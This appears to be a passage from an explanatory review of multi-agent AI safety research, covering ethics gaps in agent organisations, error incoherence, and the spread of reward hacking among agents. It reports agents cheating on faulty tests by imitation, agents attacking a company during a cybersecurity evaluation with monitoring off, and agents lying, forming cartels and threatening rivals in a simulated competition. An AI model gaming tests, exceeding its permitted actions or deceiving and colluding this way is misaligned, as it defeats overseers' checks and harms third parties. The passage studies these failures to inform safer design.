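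The gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 on two of the three kinds of task, which supports the sceptic's expectation that better models will help. On news recommendations, Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically both alone and in organisations, but the gap between the two stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models. GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when working alone, and GPT-5-mini's organisations struggled even to send emails in the right format. These models are well behind today's best, so the study is better evidence that such a gap can exist than of how large it is now.

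### Division of labour or conflict

Shen and colleagues' transcripts point mainly to the division of labour. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider them. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards such as filters for sensational headlines, but 37 of 50 organisations relied on a language model alone. As with R in the shop, the requirement applied to the whole task and got lost when the manager split the task up.

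With Opus 4.1, software teams of two, four and eight agents all scored roughly 0.75–0.85 on ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent. The number of pairs that could clash rises from one in a team of two to 28 in a team of eight, so if clashes caused most of the gap, it should have widened considerably as teams grew. But Opus 4.5's ethics scores fell with team size, so this evidence isn't decisive.

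In two cases, disagreement between agents was useful, and the harm came from ending it without anyone considering which side was right. When some consulting agents objected, others ignored their emails and then stopped including them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed an evaluation method that favoured misinformation. The agent asked to approve it had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal without mentioning the difference.

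Shen and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately. A direct test would put the ethical requirement in every agent's brief and leave everything else unchanged. If the gap closed, the lost requirement would explain it; otherwise, the cause would more likely be how the agents deal with one another. Shen and colleagues report that simple review steps failed to close the gap, which suggests that naming a reviewer isn't enough.

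### Inconsistent and systematic error

A group that behaves badly may do so in the same way every time or in unpredictable ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these possibilities for single models using the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose a customer should pay £40. A system that always charges £50 has a bias of 10, no variance and a squared error of 100. A system that charges £30 half the time and £50 the other half also has a squared error of 100, but its average is correct, so all the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

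The researchers ran models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini many times on the same questions and programming tasks. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from inconsistency. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Model size had a less clear effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models became more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent.

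Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make accidental damage between subagents a more typical danger than a hidden plan, but the damage still wouldn't be harmless. Averaging many answers to a question reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers, but doesn't reduce bias. An agent that has already sent a payment usually can't average it with other attempts.

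The study tested single models, and its results carry over to groups only in part. If n agents answer the same question, each with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two agents' errors, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the answers of ten agents cuts the variance to a tenth of a single agent's if their errors are independent, but only to 0.55 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Language models' errors overlap. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

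Parallel subagents usually build different parts, so averaging can't cancel out their inconsistent errors, and one bad part can ruin the whole result. If 20 subagents each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently, all of them succeed only about 36% of the time.

A group can also have a systematic error that no member has on its own. In the shop, both subagents pass their own tests. If the same briefs lead subagent A to store one price per product every time, every run will produce the same conflict. If A does this in only some runs, only those runs will have the conflict. An orchestrator could find out which is happening by repeating the task with the same briefs. A rerun may avoid an occasional conflict, but removing a recurring one probably requires changing the briefs, the models or the way the task is split.

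Shen and colleagues found a shift in average ethics scores across many runs, so chance differences between attempts can't explain it. Sohl-Dickstein worked on both studies, and the results are compatible. Long tasks can make an agent's errors less predictable, and dividing a task can push the whole group in one direction.

### When agents agree too easily

Preventing every conflict might not make a group of agents safer. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation) that developers have to avoid poor coordination, conflict and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways nobody authorised, all at once.

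In Anderson's main example, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes the agents deferred to others partly because they had been trained to work as subagents. The incident is uncertain evidence about ordinary subagents because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models with weaker refusals, and the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

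*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides controlled evidence that bad behaviour can spread. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The only way to pass the test was to cheat, which the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

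In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after that agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

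When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had the same kind of fault. But some agents also cheated without a planted example. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was absent. An orchestrator that accepts work solely because it passes tests could create a similar incentive.

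These results are stronger evidence for unintended group behaviour than the formal examples, because they come from real models under controlled conditions. But the behaviour spread through imitation rather than conflict, and more disagreement would have helped. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when a teammate had cheated and nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two. The warning had to come before the system approved the cheat. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

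Training agents to resist one another can itself lead to misbehaviour. Anderson describes how Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, after which Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Agents that hold firmly to their own goals may also escalate a conflict, as they did when Anthropic gave them incompatible migration tasks. Agents that defer readily avoid such fights but may join in when others misbehave.

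The same trade-off applies to how much subagents see of one another's work. Sharing full traces, as Yan advised in 2025, would help them notice incompatible assumptions, but it would also expose them to one another's cheats. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Separate contexts can therefore limit the spread of bad behaviour, but they can also hide a conflict between two subagents. An orchestrator could keep the contexts separate, pass on only the facts and design choices that other subagents need, and send objections to someone with the authority to stop the work.
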